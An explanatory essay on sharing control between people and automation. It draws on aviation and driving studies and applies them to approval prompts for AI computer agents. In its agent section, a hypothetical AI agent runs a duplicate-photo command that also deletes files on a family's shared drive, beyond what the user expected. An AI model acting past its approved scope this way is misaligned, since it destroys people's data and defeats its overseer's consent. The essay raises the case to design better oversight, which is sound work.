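Critics object that levels of autonomy describe how much the machine does but leave out almost everything about how the machine and the person depend on each other. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues list half a dozen approaches to cooperation between people and machines, including supervisory control and adjustable autonomy. They argue that all of these approaches use levels of autonomy both to measure the machine and to decide who gets which task.

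The habit of dividing work this way is older than the ten levels. In 1951 Fitts and colleagues compared what people do better with what machines do better, so that designers could give each job to the more capable party. Jamieson and Skraaning, whose simulator studies cast doubt on predictions from levels, report that this approach required large amounts of human performance data matched to the conditions of each new design. In 1985 a reviewer was still complaining that the methods assumed such data would exist. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, think the approach is well suited to well-planned settings with stable tasks, such as early twentieth-century production lines, but poorly suited to work that requires many decisions on the spot.

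Kaber and Endsley have each defended levels of automation in replies reported by the National Academies committee. They point out that levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and let researchers vary automation systematically and measure the results, and that a system can move between levels during a task. These are good reasons for experimenters to keep the scale, but they help designers less, because "level 4" does not specify what the crew must be able to see before they accept a recommendation.

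Johnson and colleagues developed interdependence analysis as an alternative and set it out most fully in *Coactive Design*. The designer breaks the job into parts and lists what each part requires. For each part, she rates how well one party could do it: reliably alone, alone but not reliably, only with help, or not at all. She then rates what the other party could add, which may be speed, reliability, something essential or nothing. Wherever one party could help the other, she writes down what each must be able to observe, predict and direct. Three rows for the diversion aid might read as follows.

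| What the job requires | The aid alone | What the crew can add | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel remaining at each airport | Can do it fully | A rough check | The wind and altitude behind the figure |
| Weather on arrival | Can do it, but not reliably | Judgement about how the fog may spread | The age of the forecast and a map of the fog |
| How long a sick passenger can wait | Cannot do it | Essential knowledge from the cabin | A way to enter a time limit and get new options |

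The last row is a required dependence, and designers will usually discover it because the aid cannot finish the job without the crew. The weather row is easier to overlook because the crew's contribution is optional. The aid will recommend an airport whether or not anyone questions the forecast, and a display that shows only the recommended airport gives the crew no chance to contribute.

SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), from a project on AI assistants in aviation, recommends considering, as early as possible in the design cycle, how people and assistants will coordinate. This is sensible because designers who analyse coordination late may find that the software never stored the information the crew needs. The designers' ratings are still estimates, and an optimistic team will underrate how much help its product requires. The National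 Academies' committee found few methods for analysing such interactions in detail and counted the work of Johnson's group among several promising ones.

### How forcefully should an aid intervene?

An aid can influence a decision without having any authority over it. Jalaeian and colleagues, who wrote the fourteen heuristics, rank technology by its assertiveness, meaning how strongly it intrudes on what the operator is doing. Their scale has seven steps, from least to most assertive:

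1. Nothing: the technology neither acts nor displays anything.
2. Displaying: it presents information without marking any of it as important.
3. Highlighting: it draws attention to some of the information.
4. Recommending: it offers a suggestion, filters out what it classes as irrelevant, or presents some other inference.
5. Interrupting: it breaks into the operator's work and requires an acknowledgement.
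6. Hard stop: it blocks the work until the operator meets some condition.
7. Takeover: it takes control and acts without the operator's input.

The steps do not correspond to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. For example, a diversion aid might block a new route until the captain has opened the weather page. It has no obvious place on their scale because it makes no decision for the captain, but it is one step short of a takeover on this scale.

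Jalaeian and colleagues advise designers to use the least assertive form of aid that is still effective. High stakes sometimes justify a more forceful aid, but a forceful aid also does more damage when it is wrong. A mistaken hard stop could delay a crew who need to turn at once, whereas an unnecessary highlight only draws a glance.

They classify any technology that filters information or draws inferences, including all AI, as at least moderately assertive. A list of the "most relevant" airports influences the crew's decision, though its designer may think of it as neutral, because the crew will probably never consider an airport that the software left off. Highlighting is hard to classify because the software has to infer what matters before it can highlight it.

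### When the computer proposes first

The claim that a mere recommendation can change how experts think has experimental support from flight planning. Software of this kind is brittle, meaning that it can fail badly in situations its designers did not anticipate. The usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested how well an expert performs that role with different kinds of help. They recruited 30 airline pilots with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, and asked them to reroute flights around bad weather. Each pilot used one of three versions of a computer tool:

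- Sketching: the pilot drew a route on a map, point by point, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- On request: the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- Automatic: the pilot had all these functions, but a recommended route was already on the screen when the problem appeared.

The pilot made the decision in every version. Ten pilots used each version, and all 30 worked through the same four problems in the same order. The table shows how many pilots in each group chose the route that the computer's automatic search favoured, or a very similar one.

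| Problem | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Storm line, good recommendation | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3. Scattered storms, poor recommendation | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Single storm, debatable recommendation | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In the first problem every pilot went north around the storms, but most of those who sketched their own route stayed further away. Layton and colleagues traced the difference to one junction. Pilots drawing a route had to choose the next leg there, so they zoomed in, saw how close the shorter leg came to the storms, and wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Pilots given a finished route looked at it on the national map, saw that it missed the storms and accepted it. Both routes were reasonable, so this problem shows that the tool influenced the pilots, but not that it harmed them. The effect was also hard to foresee. The researchers had predicted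 in general terms that recommendations would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but had not realised that this would happen in this problem.

Pilots who had requested a route accepted it as readily as those who received one without asking. Having the aid offer routes only on request would therefore not have been enough in this case, because what mattered was whether the pilot had examined the junction.

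In the third problem, the severe test, the software recommended an eastern route between two large thunderstorms that might have grown together, because it treated forecasts as certain. Four of the ten pilots in the automatic group chose that route, compared with one of the ten who sketched. Layton and colleagues cite the 40% as a reason for concern, but they report no significance test for the difference. With groups of ten, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about three times in ten.

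The pilots in the automatic group were not blindly obeying the computer. Nine of the ten looked at more than one kind of route in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several worked out a western route, saw moderate turbulence near the end of it, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then took the recommended route without asking how far to trust the forecast around it. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues conclude that "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation to guide design, because the harm came from how the display and the particular problem together shaped the pilots' reasoning.

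Withholding help had drawbacks too, because an operator who does all the work is involved but may still overlook the best option. In the second problem, four of the ten sketching pilots went south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group never looked at the wind map. In the third, one sketching pilot flew around the entire storm system and burned 24% more fuel than a sensible route required. Another found the dangerous eastern route by himself.

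*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) reports results from 27 airline dispatchers as well as 30 pilots. A recommendation that came early in a person's own evaluation affected how they assessed the situation and judged the alternatives. A poor one could push them strongly towards a poor decision. The pilots appear to be the same 30, so the new evidence comes from the dispatchers. Their results make it less likely that the effect is limited to pilots, although both groups used the same tool.

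Layton and colleagues suggest having the computer find the best route of each kind, such as one north and one south of a storm, and show them together. The pilot would have to look at the weather to choose between them. They had not tested this design, and they warn that people may fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one. For the diversion aid, this design would mean showing two or three airports with different strengths, next to the weather that might rule each of them out. This would be level 3 instead of level 4, and would still spare the crew most of the search.

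### Should the machine always defer?

Jalaeian and colleagues cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example of why automation should defer to people. Software known as MCAS pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In both accidents the sensor was wrong. The pilots could counter each movement with a switch on the control wheel, but MCAS started again a few seconds after they released the switch.

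The pilots had a way to stop it. Two switches between their seats cut the power to the motor that MCAS used. The crew in the first accident never used these switches, and Boeing had not described MCAS in their manual. The second crew did use them, could not then move the tail surface by hand, and restored the power. An override protects people only if they can recognise that they need it and make it work in time. Jalaeian and colleagues make the general point, under a separate heuristic, that people need both the ability and the time to intervene, or they will be held responsible for actions they could not have controlled.

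Software sometimes has to act without the operator's approval, as the automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter does. The system takes over the controls when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The pilot may have blacked out in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up or become absorbed in a target. Asking the pilot to approve a climb would not work, because he has already missed the danger and would have no time to answer. The National Academies' committee notes that the system has been credited with saving several lives, though it may also encourage complacency. The committee gives cybersecurity as another field where software may have to act because people are too slow.

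These cases suggest a rule that compares two lengths of time. The first is the time available before the situation becomes irrecoverable. The second is the time a person needs to notice the problem, judge it and respond:

time needed = time to notice + time to judge + time to respond

The designer then asks what happens if nobody answers.

| | No answer leaves things safe | No answer leads to harm |
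|---|---|---|
| More time available than needed | Propose, and wait for approval | Propose early, then press harder as time runs down |
| Less time available than needed | Let the opportunity pass | Act, announce it and let the operator override |

The F-16 belongs in the bottom right-hand cell of the table. The diversion aid starts in the top right, because the crew has plenty of time to consider the options, but the aircraft will eventually run out of fuel if they never respond. Overtaking a slow lorry belongs on the left, because a driver who ignores the proposal just stays behind the lorry.

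The 737 MAX shows that designers must also compare the time operators would need to correct the machine's mistakes with the time they would have. Automatic action is arguably justified when an aircraft's nose is dangerously high, since a stall can develop quickly. But MCAS could act on data from a single faulty sensor, and a crew then had to find the cause among several simultaneous alarms while the aircraft was descending. They needed more time to stop the mistaken action than they had. When operators cannot stop a mistaken action in time, the automation needs a more reliable way of detecting the danger, or strict limits on how far and how often it can act.

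The rule is an inference from a few clear cases, and it depends on the designer using accurate times. The time needed should be measured in people who have been supervising automation for a while, because one minute without steering delayed the drivers in Louw and colleagues' simulator. It should also allow for slow responders, since around half of operators will be too late if a design works only for the average one.

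Some systems change who is in charge as conditions change. The National Academies' committee calls this adaptive automation when the system sets its own level of automation, and adaptable automation when the operator sets it. A 2021 review by Calhoun found that adaptable automation generally led to better performance and a more manageable workload, and that people preferred it, although there were few studies. An operator who chooses the level can prepare for the change. But operators may be too busy to switch when they most need help, and an unconscious pilot cannot switch at all. A reasonable compromise is to let the operator set the level in ordinary conditions and reserve automatic takeover for emergencies that leave no time to ask.

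The same comparison applies to the veto in level 6. A captain with 30 seconds to cancel a turn can look at the map and decide. If he had only two seconds, he would probably still be reading the message when the aircraft began to turn, so the aid would in practice be working at level 7.

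## Does asking for approval keep the operator involved?

Under management by consent, the machine acts only after a person approves, so an airliner's captain does not face the countdown that comes with a veto. The approval step can keep him from becoming a passive observer, but only if he works out what he is agreeing to, because pressing a button takes very little thought.

To approve an action under management by consent, the operator must know what the aid is about to do, including any side effects, and compare it with what he wants. He has to do this whenever the aid asks, however busy he is. Management by exception spares him the interruptions but requires him to keep watching. The aid may announce what it is about to do, but it doesn't wait for an answer, so he must notice any problem himself and object in time. If his mind wanders, the aid goes ahead without him, whereas under management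 by consent the work stops until he answers.

An operator who manages by exception must also decide when to step in. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods examined plans to let aircraft choose more of their own flight path, with air traffic controllers handling only the exceptions. A controller who steps in early has little evidence that anything is wrong and may disrupt a flight that would have been fine. If she waits for better evidence, she has less time to act on it.

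### What pilots prefer and what they notice

Airline pilots strongly prefer management by consent, in which automation acts only with their approval. *Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences* reports a survey of 206 pilots, who most often gave control as their reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception, in which automation acts unless they intervene, when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. In the same survey, 78.2% of the pilots said that automation had surprised them at some point, which is a reason to doubt that having authority over automation leads to understanding it.

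Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether pilots use the power of consent well. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Every descent contained a different conflict that gave the pilot a reason to refuse or step in. Some were what Olson and Sarter call goal conflicts, in which the problem lies in the clearance itself. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, give the example of an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is sound but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot did not expect, by doing too little, too much or something different.

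The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so allowed actions they had reason to stop. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, offers an explanation. Pilots of highly automated aircraft no longer scan all their instruments in a regular pattern. They check particular indications to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. They therefore notice when the automation fails to do something, but when it does something extra, they have no reason to check the indication that would show it. The runway change that silently deleted a pilot's altitude limits was an example of such an extra action. According to Olson, the designers reasoned that a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, so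 the old limits would no longer apply, but in this case the new runway was parallel to the old one.

Putting the information somewhere on a screen does not solve this. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page that could reveal an error still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

He also describes how pilots knew less about the current state of the aircraft when the cockpit system loaded clearances automatically, and were less likely to catch the impossible "descent". When the aircraft began to climb, some of them lost time looking for a fault in the autopilot. Entering an altitude by hand is tedious, but it probably gives the pilot a chance to compare the new number with the old one. Replacing the typing with an "accept" button removes that chance, even though the pilot keeps the same authority.

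Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to missed conflicts. Pilots who trusted air traffic control may have assumed that a controller's instruction must be sound. The reason for the effect of low trust is unclear, since one would expect sceptical pilots to check more, but it suggests that wary users may not read prompts as carefully as designers hope.

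Asking for consent probably works less well in ordinary flying than these results suggest. Every descent in the study contained a conflict, whereas most clearances are fine in ordinary flying, and people who expect nothing to be wrong tend to look less carefully. The study also does not show how often such conflicts arise in practice.

### NASA's diversion aid

Poor feedback was part of the problem, so a fair test of consent would give operators an aid that shows the reasons for its recommendations. NASA built one for choosing an alternate airport. The aid, described by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues in *Human-Automation Teaming*, grew out of research on whether one pilot could fly an airliner with support from automation and ground staff. Dispatchers and pilots who tried an early version liked it but could not always tell why it ranked the airports as it did. One was unsure whether it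 put weather, distance or time first, so relied more on personal judgement.

The later version followed three principles. It showed its reasoning, took input from the operator and left execution to the operator. On the flight deck it worked like this:

1. An alert, usually on a tablet, tells the pilot that something has gone wrong, such as a fire in a wheel well.
2. The pilot selects a "play", a prepared plan for that type of event. The choice sets how much weight the planner gives to factors such as arrival time and available medical or maintenance services.
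3. The planner recommends four diversion routes and shows the risk of each, along with the factors behind it.
4. The pilot can move sliders to change the weights and ask for new recommendations.
5. The pilot decides, gets clearance from air traffic control and carries out the diversion.

Twelve airline pilots each flew six simulated emergencies, three with this full version and three with a plainer one that listed four recommended routes without reasons or sliders. With the plainer version, the pilots also used paper checklists instead of electronic ones.

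| | What pilots said about the full aid | What the tests recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | They clearly preferred it | No separate measure |
| Workload | It reduced their workload | No significant difference in ratings after each flight |
| Situation awareness | No clear preference for either version | No significant difference in ratings after each flight |
| Trust | Some features let them judge recommendations for themselves | No significant difference in trust ratings |
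| Speed | It made diversion decisions easier | Almost the same time to deal with each event |
| Work with ground dispatchers | It made coordination easier and quicker | No separate measure |

The ratings in the right-hand column are also self-reports, but the pilots gave them right after flying and did not have to compare the versions from memory. The most reliable measurements are of where pilots looked. With the full aid, they looked at the tablet about 47% of the time, compared with 34% with the plain one, and they looked less at paper documents. These differences may be due to the electronic checklist as much as to the explanations.

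The pilots also made little use of their chance to direct the planner. Five of the twelve never moved a slider, and two more moved one in only one flight. However, they did not simply accept the top suggestion. In the most severe emergencies, four of the twelve took the highest-ranked route with the full aid, and four rejected every recommendation. With the plain aid, six took the highest-ranked route and three rejected every recommendation.

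The test had only 12 pilots, with little training on the tools, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also leaves open whether consent itself helps, because the pilot executed the diversion in both conditions, with explanations in one and without them in the other. The pilots' preference matters for whether airlines and crews would accept the aid, but it is weak evidence that the aid kept the pilots better informed.

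### When the operator is a computer user

AI agents have brought management by consent to people with no training in supervising automation. An agent here is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps on someone's computer, such as editing files, running commands or filling in web forms. Before a step that might do harm, the agent can show a permission prompt and wait for the user to allow or refuse the step.

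Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on her laptop. The agent proposes to empty her downloads folder, where she keeps her tax records. This is a goal conflict, and she will probably catch it if the prompt names the folder. Later the agent asks to run a command that deletes duplicate photographs. The command also follows a shortcut to a drive she shares with her family and deletes files there. This is an implementation conflict in which the software does more than she expects, the type the pilots missed most often. The prompt may be one line of code, which may not mention the shared drive.

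The comparison with pilots has limits. An airline pilot is an expert who flies under time pressure. The laptop user can usually stop and think, but she may not understand the command however long she looks at it, and she may have started the agent so that she could do something else.

The user also sees far more approval prompts than a pilot sees clearances, and almost all of them are harmless. People respond less to something that recurs without consequence, which is called habituation. A user who has approved a hundred harmless commands has learned, correctly, that approving is nearly always safe, so she has little reason to read the next prompt closely. A driver who confirms one lane change after another, or a doctor who clicks through alerts, could learn the same habit.

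Many agents let the user approve a type of action for the rest of the session or turn the prompts off. This moves her from management by consent to management by exception, where the agent proceeds unless she interrupts it. An experienced user who knows which steps tend to go wrong might watch those and stop the agent when needed, and so have more control than a novice who approves every prompt unread. But if she turns off the prompts and leaves the room, nobody is supervising the agent. A designer can't tell these users apart by counting approvals, and would need to know when they interrupt the agent and whether they do so in time.

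Operators also need to be able to interrupt a system when they don't understand what has gone wrong. Olson recounts the 1994 crash of an Airbus at Nagoya, which happened after the co-pilot accidentally engaged a mode that commands a climb away from the runway. The crew kept trying to land and pushed against the autopilot, but that design did not let them override it by force. They needed to disconnect it, but they had not worked out what it was doing. For an agent, the equivalent of disconnecting the autopilot is a stop button that halts every action under way, including any programs the agent has started, without asking the user to identify the faulty one.

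### What a miss rate lets through

Some simple arithmetic shows how prompts can fail even when users catch a fair share of the bad ones. The numbers here are invented. Suppose an agent asks for permission 50 times a day on 250 working days, and one request in 500 is harmful. That makes 12,500 prompts a year, of which 25 are harmful. If the user misses 60% of those, the number that get through is

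12,500 × 1/500 × 0.6 = 15

The prompts have stopped ten harmful actions, but 12,490 of them interrupted the operator without stopping anything. Reading each prompt for 20 seconds would take about 69 hours a year.

A researcher could learn almost nothing from the user's approval rate about how carefully she reviews prompts. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of the prompts, the share that deserve approval, while the user who misses 60% of the harmful ones would approve 99.92%. To tell them apart, the researcher has to deliberately insert proposals that ought to be refused and count how many people refuse them, as Olson and Sarter did with their conflicts.

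Suppose a filter approves nine in ten requests automatically, leaving the user five prompts a day. With fewer to read, she misses only 20% of the harmful ones among them. How many harmful actions go ahead then depends on how many of them the filter sends to her.

| Arrangement | Prompts a year | Harmful actions never shown | Shown but missed | Total let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompts | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
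| Prompt for every request | 12,500 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Filter that shows 90% of harmful actions | 1,250 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7 |
| Filter that shows 50% of harmful actions | 1,250 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 15 |

The better filter more than halves the number of harmful actions that get through. The user could also spend a full minute on each prompt, and this would take only 21 hours a year. The weaker filter does no better than asking every time, though it is much less tiresome. In general, if a filter shows the user a share *c* of the harmful actions and she misses a share *m* of those, the share of harmful actions that get through is 1 − *c*(1 − *m*).

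The calculation relies on the miss rate falling when prompts become rarer. That is plausible, but a user who sees few prompts may also assume that the agent is working correctly. Misses are also unlikely to be independent, because a user who misreads one type of command will probably approve it every time. The total counts a misplaced file the same as a deleted archive, so a designer should also weigh each action by the damage it could do.

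### Fewer prompts, plan previews and easy reversal

Ranking actions by consequence fits the preferences of the pilots in the survey, who were more willing to let the automation act without their consent when a task was not critical. They were also more willing when they were busy or short of time, but that preference is a poorer guide to design. Time pressure made pilots worse at catching conflicts, so asking them more often would not have helped much, but letting the automation go ahead would have removed the pause before it acted. If a consequential action can wait, the aid should hold it until the operator has time to look.

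A test of the same NASA planner in a ground station suggests that people do redirect their effort when an aid shows them the risk. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues had 12 airline pilots divert several aircraft under time pressure. The planner gave its recommendation alone, with the estimated chance of a successful landing, or with both the estimate and the reasons for it. When the recommendation carried a low risk, pilots looked into alternatives for 74% of aircraft without an estimate, 38% with one and 37% with the reasons as well. When the risk was high, they looked into alternatives about three-quarters of the time in every condition.

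The risk estimate let pilots save their effort for the hard cases, as a ranked set of prompts should. The written reasons seem to have made little difference to how much they checked. But pilots who saw an estimate looked up the weather reports and landing charts behind a recommendation for only 28% to 44% of aircraft, compared with 62% to 65% without one. The planner always recommended the best option by its own calculation, so the study cannot show whether pilots would have caught a wrong estimate. If an agent labels a destructive command "low risk", the operator may skip the check that would have stopped it. An agent that has misunderstood a task is also likely to misjudge the risk of its own actions. Fixed rules outside the agent, such as always asking before sending anything off the computer or deleting the only copy of a file, are cruder but do not depend on the agent's judgement.

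A plan preview replaces many small approvals with one larger one. The agent lists the steps it intends to take, and the user edits or approves the list before anything happens. She sees how the steps fit together and can correct a misunderstood goal before the agent works on it for an hour. In the laptop example, a plan that included "empty the downloads folder" would give her a good chance to object.

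But approving a plan in advance does little to prevent implementation conflicts, because the details that cause them often do not exist yet. "Delete duplicate photographs" sounds harmless, and the shortcut to the shared drive is discovered only when the agent reaches that step. Approving each step shows the user more of the details, but it makes the overall direction harder to see and brings back the frequent prompts. Layton and colleagues also found that pilots tended to accept finished routes without studying them closely, and finished plans have the same drawback. Making users form their own view first might counter this, but it would take up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

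A sensible combination is for the user to approve the plan once and for the agent to ask again only before a step that would go beyond the plan or be hard to undo. The prompt should then list the step's effects as well as the command. For a deletion, it should show how many files the agent will delete, where they are and which of them lie outside the folder the user named. The experiment with pilots supports drawing attention to what is unexpected, because people did not think to look there. However, the experiment did not test this kind of prompt, and software cannot always work out a command's effects before running it.

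If the agent saves a copy of everything it is about to change, the user can judge the actual result and restore the old version. She no longer has to predict what a command will do, which the pilots failed to do. The agent can also skip the prompt for most reversible actions, leaving her more attention for emails, payments and public posts, which she cannot take back.

Someone still has to notice the error before it can be reversed, and delay makes that harder. Olson observes that navigation data a pilot enters before taxiing may not affect the flight until hours later, when the connection is easy to miss. The user who loses files from a shared drive may not look for them until the following month, so the saved copies must last at least that long. Showing her a short list of changes when the agent finishes would help her find the error sooner.

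Cancelling a command may also fail to undo its effects. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 bound for Cali, in Colombia, entered "R" to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo. The flight computer selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and turned the aircraft almost right round. The crew needed nearly a minute to realise that they were off course, and by then the aircraft had been descending among mountains in the wrong direction. They could correct the entry in seconds, but that did not return the aircraft to its earlier position, and it crashed into a mountain.

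## Should a car overtake only when the driver says so?

A Level 2 car that comes up behind a slow lorry can follow it or pull out, and some can steer through the lane change by themselves. Designers have to decide how much say the driver gets. In a driver-initiated manoeuvre, she decides to overtake and starts it, usually with the indicator lever, and the car may then steer. In a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the car proposes to overtake and waits for her approval. In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the car pulls out without any input from her.

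IIHS researchers recommended in *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020) that partly automated cars should not change lanes or overtake without driver input, even where the technology can do it. Manufacturers were already moving the other way. BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Tesla sold cars that changed lanes when the driver used the indicator, and Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot could change lanes and leave the motorway without any trigger from the driver on roads that Tesla had mapped.

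### The recommendations and the argument behind them

The advice on overtaking is one of several recommendations for Level 2 systems in *Addressing driver disengagement and proper system use* (Mueller, Reagan and Cicchino, 2021). The paper recommends that these systems monitor drivers for signs of disengagement, draw them back with escalating reminders and penalise those who keep ignoring the reminders. The system should also keep drivers involved before their attention slips, by sharing the steering with them and leaving lane changes to them. It should work only on the roads and in the conditions it was designed for, and make those limits and the driver's duties clear. Because training has limits, the system should be intuitive even to people who have had none.

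Mueller and colleagues ask manufacturers to adopt the recommendations as a whole, since following only some of them might make disengagement more dangerous. With overtaking, for example, a manufacturer could require the driver to approve each lane change but never check whether she had looked at the road. She might then press the button out of habit while feeling that she was supervising.

The argument about overtaking starts from earlier research, cited by the institute, which found that drivers have more trouble staying vigilant as automation becomes more sophisticated and reliable. A Level 2 system already controls the car's lane position and following distance. If the driver still decides when to overtake, she has a reason to keep track of how fast the lorry ahead is going, what is beside her and what is coming up behind. Once the car makes that decision too, she has much less use for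 this information and will probably stop collecting it, even though she still needs it to notice when the car is about to make a mistake.

Other research supports part of this. The Department for Transport review cites two studies in which drivers looked in their mirrors less often and for less time with Level 2 automation than without it. Endsley and Kiris also explained their own results by saying that people who merely receive decisions stop working through the situation. But the institute's researchers based their advice on a review of dozens of academic studies and did not test the overtaking rule in their own experiment.

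It is also unclear how much driver input the recommendation requires. IIHS warns that drivers are more likely to lose track of the traffic when they only have to flick a lever to overtake. They may feel falsely secure and start the manoeuvre without checking that the next lane is empty, even though some owner's manuals tell them to check. The institute even advises against enabling automatic lane changes on cars that have them. Read strictly, then, the recommendation is that the driver should do the steering, and pushing the indicator or tapping "yes" would not be enough. A looser reading, under which any deliberate input is enough, is easier for manufacturers to accept, but the argument supports it less well.

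### Nine seconds behind a lorry

Whether a car can ask the driver before overtaking depends on how much time there is. Suppose the driver is travelling at 120 km/h and the lorry, 100 metres ahead, is travelling at 80 km/h. The gap closes at 40 km/h, or about 11 metres a second, so she will reach the lorry in about nine seconds.

She can't spend all nine seconds deciding. The car should settle about two seconds behind the lorry, which is 44 metres at 80 km/h. If it slows at a moderate rate of 2 metres per second squared, it uses up another 31 metres of the gap while doing so. The time she has to answer before the car must begin to slow is

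(gap when the car asks − following distance − gap used up in slowing) ÷ closing speed

With a gap of 100 metres, this is (100 − 44 − 31) ÷ 11, or about two seconds. With 200 metres, it is about 11 seconds. Two seconds is too short for someone to read a message, check the mirrors and judge the speed of a car behind. Eleven seconds is probably enough for most drivers who were already watching the road.

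If the driver doesn't answer in time, the car slows down and follows the lorry. Half a minute behind the lorry adds ten seconds to her journey, and ten kilometres behind it adds two and a half minutes. A late answer matters more when she needs to change lanes to reach her exit, though missing the exit only means a detour.

A late answer from the driver is more awkward than no answer, because the car may already have slowed. Before it slows, the car can join the overtaking lane at the speed of the traffic there. Once it has dropped to 80 km/h, a car doing 120 km/h in that lane closes on it at 11 metres a second, so the driver has to find a much larger gap. A sensible system would withdraw its proposal when the car starts to slow, and make a new one only when there is room to accelerate.

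### Who does the steering?

Madigan, Louw and Merat, in *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers' lane changing*, tested something close to the strict reading in 2018. Twenty-nine drivers aged 21 to 60 used a motorway simulator at the University of Leeds. Each completed three drives, in varying order, and overtook 12 slow vehicles in each:

- In the manual drive, they did everything themselves.
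- In the partly automated drive, the car held its lane and distance, but they had to take back control to overtake and switch the automation on again afterwards.
- In the third drive, they pushed the indicator lever and the car carried out the overtaking. They still had to monitor the road and the system.

| | Manual | Driver takes over to overtake | Car overtakes after indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
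| Time from slow vehicle's appearance to signalling | 6.0 s | 7.1 s | 5.9 s |
| Time gap to that vehicle on signalling | 3.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.3 s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 0.73 m/s² | 0.88 m/s² | Not compared |
| Drivers who preferred this automated system | – | 36.7% | 60% |

Drivers who had to take over signalled about a second later than in the other drives. They also pulled out more sharply and varied their speed more than when they drove manually throughout. Their steering became smoother with practice but was still rougher than in manual driving after 12 attempts, and their speed did not become steadier. An earlier study cited by Madigan and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over from automation. The drivers here had finished overtaking in under 30 seconds.

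The differences are modest. A sideways acceleration of 0.88 m/s² is less than a tenth of gravity, and some of the roughness may come from how drivers switched off the automation, since many did so by turning the wheel more than two degrees. Still, the result counts against the strict reading of the recommendation. If a driver has to take over completely every time she wants to pass a lorry, she makes the same abrupt change from supervising to steering that caused trouble in Louw and colleagues' emergency scenario. Sharing the steering between driver and car might avoid this.

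The experiment is weaker evidence about drivers' awareness than later readers have assumed. The Department for Transport review cites the later signalling as evidence that Level 2 drivers had reduced situation awareness. Madigan and colleagues suggest that drivers used the extra second to check the traffic and the system, but add that the drivers may just have been moving their hands and feet into position. The researchers did not ask drivers what they had noticed, and published no analysis of where the drivers looked. The overtaking lane was also always empty, so checking the mirrors would have made no difference to how well a driver did.

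In all three of the study's drives, people signalled when they were 10 to 11 seconds from hitting the vehicle in front. At the closing speed in the lorry example, that is 110 to 120 metres away. A car that waited until 100 metres to propose overtaking would therefore do so after many drivers would have signalled on their own.

### What happens when the car asks?

A group at Ulm University in Germany studied driver-confirmed overtaking on a two-lane country road. Their simulated car had Level 4 automation, which can drive unsupervised under certain conditions. It travelled at 100 km/h until it came up behind a vehicle doing 70 km/h, which blocked its sensors from detecting oncoming traffic. The car then asked the driver, who might have a better view, whether to overtake. Once it had pulled out far enough for its sensors to detect traffic beyond the slower vehicle, it could finish overtaking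 without the driver's help.

*Click or Hold* (Walch, Mühl and colleagues, 2018) compared two ways for drivers to approve an overtaking manoeuvre. Participants either tapped a touchscreen button once or held it down until the car reached the other lane, and letting go cancelled the manoeuvre. Until the request for approval appeared, they did a memory task, judging whether each new letter matched one they had seen shortly before. The 16 participants rated tapping as easier to use, at 91.6 points out of 100 against 84.5 for holding, and reported about the same mental workload with both. With either method, 14 of the 16 would not have preferred to overtake manually. The researchers thought that holding the button might help drivers remember that they were still involved, but these results don't test that idea because they cover only ease of use, workload and preference.

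*Cooperative Overtaking* (Walch, Woide and colleagues, 2019) then examined mistaken approvals. Thirty-two people, with an average age of about 24, first approved 12 manoeuvres while doing the same memory task between prompts. The oncoming lane was clear at every prompt. Then, without warning, the prompt appeared with an oncoming car about 246 metres away. The cars were approaching each other at roughly 170 km/h, so they would meet in about five seconds. Participants had been taking about two and a half seconds to approve.

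Only eight of the 32 waited for the oncoming car to pass. In 20 cases the automation had to cancel a manoeuvre that the driver had approved. Six of the 16 people who tapped had two manoeuvres cancelled. Some may have been pressing the button until the car accepted, relying on its safety check instead of making their own. One participant who had two manoeuvres cancelled said afterwards that "one clicks too thoughtless on the overtake button".

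Eye tracking showed that, while there was an oncoming car, only six of the 27 participants with usable data glanced at the rear-view mirror before approving, although a car behind might have been about to overtake them. They looked at that mirror slightly more when the road ahead was clear. They spent most of their time looking at the road in front, where the danger was greater in this scenario. The same habit would be more serious on a motorway, where the danger in changing lanes comes mainly from behind.

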